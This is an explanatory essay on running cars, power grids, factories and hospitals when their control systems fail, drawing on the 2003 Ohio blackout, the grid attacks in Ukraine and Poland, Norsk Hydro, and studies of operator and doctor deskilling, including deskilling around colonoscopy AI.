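A carmaker can put the electronic and manual releases in one handle, so that people don't have to search for the manual one. The first part of the pull closes a switch, and the electronic latch opens the door. If the door doesn't open, pulling further moves a cable that releases the latch mechanically. The Chinese standard accepts repeated operation, so it allows a handle that takes a second pull. Tesla's design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, said in September 2025 that the company was working on combining the two releases.

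With such a handle, the passenger in the burning car would not need to know that the power had failed. She would still take 10 seconds to notice the fire, then perhaps 2 to reach the handle and 3 to pull it fully. At 15 seconds in total, she would be faster than the driver who already knew about the separate lever. Panic also helps, because a frightened person whose door doesn't open will probably pull harder. The control column on older 737s had the same advantage, since pulling back also stopped a runaway trim motor, whereas the Lexus start button ignored short presses.

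A combined handle has drawbacks. A frameless window normally drops slightly before the door opens. When the power is out, a mechanical pull can open the door without lowering the window, which can damage the seal. A door that opens too easily is also dangerous, especially beside a child in a moving car. The existing American standard is meant to keep doors shut in a crash so that people are not thrown out. A new rule would have to preserve that protection while letting people escape moments later.

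The mechanical part can also deteriorate unnoticed, because the electronic latch usually opens the door before the cable is needed. A mechanic can check for this by disconnecting the 12-volt battery and pulling every handle. China's power-off test is a similar check for new models, but a car whose model passed could still have a seized cable ten years later.

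## Running grids, factories and hospitals without the control system

A passenger in a burning car only has to find and pull one lever. When a power company loses its control system, its staff may have to watch and switch breakers at dozens of sites across a region, possibly for months. Two of the conditions for a usable fallback then matter much more: staff must be able to see what the process is doing, and there must be enough of them.

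### The silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people in eight US states and Canada without power (Shepard, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, 2003). It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. Its operators had a way to prevent the blackout and more than half an hour to act, but they did not know anything was wrong.

Grid operators cannot watch every reading from every line, so they rely on alarms. FirstEnergy's computers collected readings through a SCADA system, displayed them, and sounded an alarm when something important changed, such as a line tripping (disconnecting automatically after a fault). *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute.

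| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing, because no alarm covered a failure of the alarms |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails and a backup takes over | The computer staff get an automatic page but do not tell the operators |
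| 14:54 | The backup server fails | The same happens again |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hits a tree and trips | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hits a tree and trips | The regional coordinator phones at 15:36 about a possible overload |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | An operator tells the computer staff at 15:42 that the alarms are not working |
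| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout spreads out of control | |

The alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. When the main server failed, the backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled one. Because the backup ran the same software, it was exposed to the same fault, and it failed 13 minutes later.

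Most of the system still collected accurate readings and passed them on to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked their screens one by one. That would have been slow, particularly while both servers were down, when a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take 59 seconds.

The control room also had strip charts, which record readings with pens on a moving roll of paper. Most of the pens got their signal from the failed computers, so they drew straight lines at the last valid reading as the paper kept moving. The lines looked like readings from a very steady grid, and the task force found no sign that anyone noticed the charts had failed. A few charts received analog signals directly and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, so operators could learn little from them about their own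 lines.

The telephone was a better second source, because AEP, a nuclear plant, the regional coordinators and FirstEnergy's own field staff all called with relevant information. But the operators compared the calls with their screens, which showed no alarms, and trusted the screens. One operator dismissed AEP's report of the 14:27 trip as wrong or irrelevant.

The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided another check. It had a program that estimated the state of the whole grid and fed a second program that predicted overloads. At about 13:00 an analyst fixed a problem with the first program, forgot to turn its automatic schedule back on, and went to lunch. A missing update about a line in another company's area then kept the first program from working until shortly before the cascade. MISO's failure was independent of the failure in FirstEnergy's alarm software, but the two coincided.

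### What working alarms could have changed

The task force concluded that by about 15:46 the only way to avert the blackout was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators' final report said FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. An alarm at 15:05 would have given FirstEnergy's operators about 40 minutes to find out what was happening and decide what to do, compared with about one minute for the operators at Hatch, whose turbine displays froze.

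The North American grid reliability organisation's report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (NERC, 2004), blames the decisions of people and organisations and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". Much of what happened supports this view. FirstEnergy had let trees grow so tall that the first line to fail for good did so at only 44% of its rated load. The company also did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line, so its operators might have underestimated the danger even if they had seen the alarm.

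But leaving the alarms without a monitor was also a decision, and it would have been easy to change. The alarm software could have sent a regular signal to a separate lamp. The lamp would have gone out if the signal stopped, which would have made it fail-safe, like the old railway signals.

Repairing the system during the emergency was much harder. FirstEnergy's computer staff discussed a complete restart with the operators after 15:42. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even fewer tools for an unknown length of time.

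### What a second gauge must not share

FirstEnergy's charts froze by accident, but an attacker can falsify readings deliberately. Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it interfered with the machines. A flat line might eventually make an operator suspicious, but replayed readings rise and fall as live ones do.

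Many grids are vulnerable to simpler versions of this trick. IEEE Spectrum's *Upgrade Coming to Grid Cybersecurity in US* reports that the SCADA equipment in many substations cannot check who sent a message, so an intruder can mislead operators by altering or replaying messages.

A second gauge is therefore useful only if it avoids the part that has failed or that an intruder controls.

| Part shared with the main display | What can happen to both |
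|---|---|
| Sensor | It sticks, and both show the same wrong value |
| Controller that reports the reading | Malware makes it report normal values |
| Network | A flood of traffic delays both |
| Computer that drives the display | It freezes, and both show old values |
| Power supply | Both go blank |

In the tank example, a glass tube on the side of the tank shares none of these. A new control room dial that gets its reading from the PLC shares at least two, although it may look just as old-fashioned. The FirstEnergy charts were on paper, but most of them depended on the same computers as the screens.

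An independent gauge must still measure the right thing, which FirstEnergy's surviving frequency charts did not. Operators also need to decide in advance what to do when two readings disagree, since under pressure they will probably believe the one they use every day. At FirstEnergy, a rule requiring operators to call someone at the substation after any outside report of a tripped line might have helped more than another screen.

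FCW (2016) suggests that utilities install sensors that either communicate separately from the control system or have no control functions for an attacker to exploit. This seems better than replacing digital equipment with analog everywhere. Gib Sorebo, a security strategist at the contractor Leidos, told the magazine that turning parts of the grid analog could make them harder to monitor from the control room, and he recommended it only for certain critical parts.

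### The attack on Ukraine's grid

FirstEnergy's operators never began to respond. In Ukraine twelve years later, operators could see what was happening but could no longer stop it from their desks.

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company watched their cursors move by themselves and open substation breakers. Intruders attacked three regional companies within about half an hour, and roughly 225,000 customers lost power. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, the intruders emailed infected documents to office staff, stole passwords, and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control networks. They appear to have had access for more than six months before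 the blackout.

The attackers opened the breakers themselves rather than through malware, mostly by using the operators' own software in the ordinary way. An operator could have closed the breakers again just as easily, so the attackers also disabled what the companies would need to recover.

| What the companies needed | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| Operators' workstations | Locked the operators out and later wiped many of the machines |
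| Remote commands to substations | Corrupted the software in the converters that carried the commands |
| Backup power for computers and phones | Scheduled it to switch off, in at least one company |
| Calls from customers | Flooded a call centre with thousands of fake calls |

The damaged converters had the greatest effect on how long the outage lasted. Even if staff had recovered every workstation, they could not have closed the breakers from the control room.

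But the substations still had manual controls, so field crews drove out, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. E&E News reported that Suzanne Spaulding, a US homeland security official, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". FCW's *Is analog the answer for securing the grid?* (2016) also attributes the quick recovery to old-fashioned controls and the people who could work them.

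Sources disagree on how many substations were disconnected and how long the outage lasted. SANS and E-ISAC counted at least 27 substations but thought the real number was higher. It must have been, because one of the three companies alone reported 30. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the total at over 50 and the outage at six hours, but according to another document from the laboratory, manual work restored power in less than four. In every account, crews restored power the same day.

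SANS and E-ISAC also rated the effect on the national power system as low, since the attack cut off a small share of Ukraine's customers for a few hours. The attack matters because of how the companies recovered and how long they then went without normal control.

### Two months of operating by hand

Idaho National Laboratory found that more than two months after the power came back, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand.

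A grid can run this way because losing SCADA does not by itself cut power. Breakers stay where they are, and current keeps flowing until something changes. SANS notes that utilities have lost SCADA for periods without any outage. The danger comes from changes such as a line failure or a rise in demand. An operator with SCADA can respond in seconds, but a company without it has to send somebody to the site.

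The companies also had to be sure the intruders were gone. E&E News reported that Michael Assante, a SANS director, asked how a utility could restore its system if it no longer trusted the devices in its own substations. A utility that reconnects too early may give the intruders another chance to attack. It can therefore make sense to keep operating manually for a long time, even after engineers have replaced the broken parts.

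*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government agency CISA, goes further than most backup plans by advising companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". A plan for a broken control system can let staff keep using any part that seems to work. But if an intruder may be controlling the system, staff would first have to disconnect it, or the intruder might reopen a breaker that a crew had just closed.

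SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. This is plausible, because automation lets a company employ fewer field crews, and the remaining crews may seldom switch anything manually. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, added that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states. But neither SANS nor Edwards gives measurements, and nobody has compared the recovery of similar grids with different levels of automation. An automated utility with many crews and regular drills might recover faster than a neglected manual one.

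Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the American utility Southern Company, was more optimistic. "The electric power industry could be run manually," he said. "We used to do it." But the industry used to have the staff for it. Assante and two colleagues recalled "Fred", a worker who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. A company that has kept its manual switches but no longer has workers like Fred must first send somebody to the substation.

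### Visiting 120 substations

Suppose that a company has 120 substations and 15 field crews. An attack has disabled remote control everywhere, and each site takes a crew an hour and a half, including the drive. If the crews share the sites equally, each has eight to visit:

time for one round = 120 sites × 1.5 hours ÷ 15 crews = 12 hours

These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on.

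| Crews available | Sites per crew | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 3 hours |
| 30 | 4 | 6 hours |
| 15 | 8 | 12 hours |
| 5 | 24 | 36 hours |

The first customers get their power back after about an hour and the last after twelve, so the order in which crews visit substations matters almost as much as the total time. A company can prevent much of the harm before crews are halfway through their visits if they start with the substations that supply hospitals and waterworks. To do this, it needs a priority list made in advance, with a copy kept outside the computers that the attackers wiped.

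By the same calculation, visiting 50 substations within six hours would take about 13 crews. Three Ukrainian companies together could apparently do roughly this, but one company with five crews could not, however good its handwheels and switches were.

One round of visits closes the breakers, but running the grid by hand requires crews to keep returning to the substations. If each of the 15 crews works 40 hours a week, they have 600 crew-hours in total. A round takes 180 crew-hours, so they can complete about three rounds a week and visit each substation roughly every two days. To visit every substation twice a day, the company would need 63 crews, about four times as many as it has. Crews can work overtime for the first few days, but overtime cannot make up the shortfall for two months.

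### Why every site needs a crew at once

Suppose that each of the company's substations needs three unplanned visits in a normal year. That makes 360 visits, or about one a day, which a single crew can handle in a morning. Fifteen crews look generous for this workload, and a manager who wants to save money could reasonably ask why the company needs so many.

The calculation works for ordinary faults because they are mostly independent and spread over the year. An attack on the control system is a common-cause failure that creates the need for 120 visits in the same minute, as many as the company normally makes in four months. A staffing plan based on the average number of faults has the same weakness as a reliability estimate that multiplies the failure rates of two channels, because both assume that failures are independent.

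Utilities deal with storms by borrowing crews from their neighbours, and SANS and E-ISAC recommend such mutual aid after cyberattacks too. Companies outside a storm's path are unharmed and can send help, but an attacker can choose companies hundreds of kilometres apart, or all the companies in a region that might otherwise help each other.

Using different software does not necessarily prevent this. The three Ukrainian companies each managed their grid with a different system, and the attackers learned to use all three. They also found equipment the companies had in common, such as the converters, and prepared the same corrupted software for many sites. The differences between the companies' systems made the attack more work, but the attackers had months to do it.

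### Remote control lost in Poland

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found that the farms' substations lost contact with the companies that run the local grids. Those companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity and there was no blackout.

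The attackers targeted the controllers that relay readings and commands between a substation and the grid company. Many of these still had their default passwords. The attackers installed corrupted software on one common type, which made the device restart endlessly. They also changed the passwords and addresses of other communication devices to delay repairs. The damage within each substation seems to have been at least partly automated, so an attacker could break equipment at many sites far faster than crews could drive between them.

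| | Ukraine, 2015 | Poland, 2025 (wind and solar) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | At least 27 substations, probably over 50 | At least 30 farms |
| Breakers | Attackers opened them | CERT Polska reports no loss of generation |
| Remote control | Lost, for over two months | Lost |
| Effect on customers | About 225,000 without power for hours | None |
| Who was on site | Crews drove to the substations | Usually nobody |

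The Polish farms kept running because their local equipment did not need the grid company's commands and the system had enough other power, so the difference in outcome does not show that they had a better manual fallback. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access that they might have disrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid at that time. If the grid company had urgently needed to disconnect a farm, its usual way of doing so would not have worked, and these substations typically have no staff on site.

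In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate faults. This was potentially more serious than the loss of remote control, because the relays should act on their own when nobody is there. The attackers could reach them over the network and log in with a default password.

### The backup link that let the attackers in

The same campaign hit a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The operators first blamed maintenance contractors. CERT Polska (2026) needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its account in August 2026.

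CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm. Substations often have a mobile data router as a backup link to the grid company. The routers use a private mobile network separate from the public internet. The attackers broke into the wind farm's network, took over its router, and searched the private network for other devices. They found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and entered the plant's control network through that controller.

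The backup link would still work if somebody cut the main line, but it also gave an intruder a path between two otherwise unconnected sites. The private network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other, which CERT Polska found to be common in Poland. CERT Polska recommends blocking such contact and trusting the private network no more than the internet.

At about seven in the morning, the attackers switched the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, the staff began resetting the controllers to their factory settings and loading saved copies of the programs. The plant was soon running again, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

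This fallback worked without handwheels because people were on site, had clean copies of the programs and could physically get at the controllers, which the password did not prevent. But the staff were repairing the controllers while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers remained there until about 10:10 and could perhaps have stopped the controllers again. The reset also erased the records that investigators would have used to identify the attackers and their methods.

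### Aluminium without computers

Factories can usually stop some lines and keep others running, so their losses during an outage show which jobs people can still do without computers. On 19 March 2019, ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment) spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company disconnected its plants from the network, and staff around the world switched to pen and paper.

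The effect depended on the kind of work. Hydro's smelters, which make the aluminium, kept producing with more manual work than usual. Stopping a smelter for more than a few hours can ruin it, because the metal solidifies inside, so Hydro had little choice but to keep them running. The division that presses aluminium into finished shapes had much more trouble, because each customer wants a different shape and the details were in the computers. Hydro's updates at the time put that division's output at about half of normal in the first days and 70 to 80% after a week, except in the unit that makes building systems, which was producing almost nothing.

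Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (around 40 million dollars), mostly from lost production and sales in that division. Its later estimates for the whole attack were roughly twice as high.

The BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. Hydro was fortunate to have their help, but a company can hardly plan on it. The workers were available because Hydro had switched to computers recently enough that they were still alive, nearby and willing. In another fifteen years, the same plants might have no such workers to call on.

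The 50% figure averages plants that ran almost normally with plants that stopped completely, so it does not mean that manual work is half as productive as computerised work. The difference between these plants is more useful for planning than the average. A plant that makes the same product every day can continue with a printed sheet of settings, while one that makes a thousand different products also needs its order book on paper.

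### Hospitals after a ransomware attack

A hospital has to keep treating the patients already inside when its computers fail. Staff can write on paper charts, carry blood results by hand and phone the pharmacy. They mostly lose access to information, such as a patient's allergies, last night's scan, and the alert that two drugs don't mix. They also need more people for the same work, because somebody has to carry every message the computers used to deliver.

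Hannah Neprash and colleagues (2022) counted 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers between 2016 and 2021, and found that about 44% disrupted care.

Measuring the harm to patients is difficult because an attacked hospital may send ambulances elsewhere and postpone operations, so the patients who still arrive could be sicker than usual. A higher death rate among them would not show that the attack had killed anyone. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay dealt with this by studying patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. They used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, and compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that had not been attacked.

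The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Among Medicare patients already admitted when an attack began, about four in 100 died in hospital, compared with about three in 100 normally. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

One extra death per 100 patients is a large effect, but the estimate is based on few deaths and could be much too high or too low. It also leaves out younger patients with other insurance, and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive further. The study does not separate the causes of the extra deaths, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on printed medication lists, more nurses or a second laboratory system.

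In May 2021, ransomware disabled the systems of a San Diego hospital group for about a month. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied the patients who went elsewhere by comparing two emergency departments at a neighbouring organisation, which had not been attacked, before and during the disruption.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | During the attack and recovery |
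|---|---|---|
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The attack can't have caused the additional strokes, so most of these patients presumably would otherwise have gone to the hospitals that had lost their computers. The departments still had all their own systems, but more than twice as many patients gave up waiting. The study compared the periods before and after a single attack, at a time when Americans were returning to hospitals after the worst of the pandemic, so some of the increase may have had other causes. It did not establish whether anybody died as a result.

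San Diego's hospitals could divert ambulances to neighbouring hospitals. If the attack had disabled those hospitals too, for example through a shared records system, patients would have had to stay where they were, cared for by however many staff could work on paper.

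## How operators lose the skill to take over

A hospital can run on paper, and a utility can close its breakers by hand, only if the staff still know how. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains how automation can take that knowledge away from the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. The argument goes roughly like this:

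1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong.
2. People build and keep their skill by doing the routine work.
3. An operator who only watches therefore gets worse at controlling the process, however good she once was.
4. When she has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She now has less.

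The most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives operators the fewest chances to practice taking over. If a plant has five crews and its controller fails once a year, each crew takes over about once in five years, which is too rare to count as practice. With a better controller that fails once in ten years, each crew takes over about once in fifty years, and most operators will retire without having done it.

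Bainbridge cited earlier studies but collected no new data. The third step most needs testing, because operators may keep some skills even after long periods without practice.

### Hand skill, diagnosis and the current state

Taking over requires three things, one of which is hand skill. In the tank example, a practised operator brings the water to a new level with a few turns of the wheel, while one who is out of practice turns it too far, overcorrects, and sets the level swinging. She then cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy control.

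An operator who takes over also needs to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people remember the knowledge needed for this only if they use it often, and understand it only if they have acted on the process and seen the results. Written procedures help, but they cannot cover every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions are inadequate.

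Finally, an operator who takes over needs to know what the process is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in seconds can't do that. The automatic controller may even have hidden the problem. If a tank leaks, the controller opens the supply valve a little more and the level looks normal, until the valve is fully open and the level suddenly drops.

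Training can maintain manual and diagnostic skills, but operators can't learn in advance what a plant will be doing when it fails. Telling them to watch closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

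### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots are a good group to test because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All had practised flying without automatic aids during their early training, but only two still sometimes did so, and none still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

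The researchers tested hand flying by turning off the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to move the controls. In a separate test, they removed the flight management computer, which tracks the route. They scored only errors large enough to matter in flight operations.

| Task without the automatic aid | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hand flying: staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
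| Hand flying: holding the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Navigation: tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Navigation: setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Navigation: recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Navigation: flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots could still fly the aircraft and work the old radio equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation test without making this kind of error.

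The pilots also diagnosed faults poorly. The researchers secretly disabled the warnings for instrument faults and then made one altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and those five drifted off their altitude. When a simulated blockage made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

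The diagnosis and navigation results fit Bainbridge's argument, but the hand-skill results don't really. The study doesn't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer controlled it, but the pilots might already have been less careful.

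A study that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971 is better evidence about forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. The hand skills that the pilots had learned well declined surprisingly little, but their memory for procedures and their ability to do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations had become significantly worse.

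### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from its cruising height of 35,000 feet into the Atlantic in under four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012).

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France 447. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) adds that the captain had left the cockpit shortly before, leaving two copilots at the controls. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly.

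The case supports Bainbridge's account of a sudden handover. The copilots went from supervising a calm flight to flying by hand at night with false airspeed readings, while trying to diagnose the fault. The readings were wrong only temporarily, so the original fault was much less dangerous than the crew's response. Most of the pilots in the 747 simulator also had trouble when blocked probes caused a similar fault.

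The crash of Air France Flight 447 is weaker evidence that pilots had lost a skill. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, so they may never have had the skill. The aircraft's design also misled them. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so automation did not make the crash inevitable.

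### The Polish colonoscopy study

AI can now help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, by marking suspicious spots on the colonoscopy video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors with access to this AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

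The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers could not fully adjust for this, because they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Detection rates also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those centres had just had an unusually good three months.

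Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But a change in the patients would also lower detection rates both with and without AI.

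Even if the drop is real, the doctors probably didn't forget how to find adenomas. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so three months of partial AI use is unlikely to have erased the skill. It could have made them less attentive. Budzyń and colleagues explain the drop this way, suggesting that people who expect help may become less focused when it is missing. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would then be the wrong explanation, although the harm to patients would be the same.

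van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on other parts of the examination, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Three of the study's authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

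### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a Norwegian trial with a different design. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

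| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial showed no lasting loss or gain of skill. The experienced doctors may have declined slightly, but a decline as large as the one in Poland is unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

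Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors switched between AI and unaided work from day to day, while the Norwegian doctors had lost the AI permanently and may have readjusted to working without it. If so, a sudden one-day outage would be more like the Polish doctors' situation, and an outage of several months would be more like the Norwegian doctors'.

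A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection after one hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,712 matched patients. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and developers of the AI were on the research team, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. Critics observed that the doctors had found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team attributed this mostly to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences could also have affected the finding of no decline.

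### How often people need to practise

The evidence gives only a rough answer, and most of it comes from aviation.

| What the person needs | What happens without practice | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skill | Mostly lasts at least four months if well learned | Occasional practice |
| Procedures and diagnosis | Significantly worse after four months | More frequent practice |
| Knowledge of the current state | Out of date as soon as the person stops following the process | Time to look before acting |

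American flying rules follow the same pattern. Pilots are allowed to fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but after six months without practice they are not allowed to fly by instruments, which demands more memory and calculation. These limits are legal minimums and don't show how quickly a refinery operator forgets how to restart a furnace. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, says that system developers have struggled for decades to maintain skills cheaply, particularly where people may rarely or never need the manual skill.

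Simulators can provide much of the practice. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Boet and colleagues (cited by Casner and colleagues) reported in 2011 that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. That is much longer than the four months in the pilot study, so the right interval between practice sessions depends on the task.

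In the 747 study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect this is because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She also suggested letting operators run the real process by hand for a short period in every shift, which would also keep them familiar with its current state.

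Practice cannot prepare operators for failures that cause harm too fast for them to respond, as the Therac-25's overdoses did. Bainbridge wrote that if engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response to such failures and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Automation can also outperform manual control. In one study that Bainbridge cited, people did better by hand when controlling a single thing, but an autopilot did better in a busy cockpit.

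A lost skill can also become unnecessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalls in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that he once worried younger colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, and the newer techniques depend on working equipment, so his experience would not reassure operators at a utility whose control system has just failed.

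### Staff who never had the skill

Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. After the 2019 cyberattack on Norsk Hydro, retired workers supplied the manual skills that current staff lacked.

A plant can lose its manual skills slowly, through staff turnover. Suppose a plant with five crews of four automates, and all 20 operators have run it by hand. Each year two operators, chosen at random, leave, and the plant replaces them with people who have only supervised the computers. After ten years, about seven of the original operators remain, enough for a manager to put at least one in every crew. After twenty years, two or three remain, so at least two crews have nobody who has run the plant by hand.

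None of the studies of experienced people measures what happens to people who never master the skill. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand skills last, but they warn that this finding assumes pilots master those skills first and may not hold if airlines cut back basic training. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

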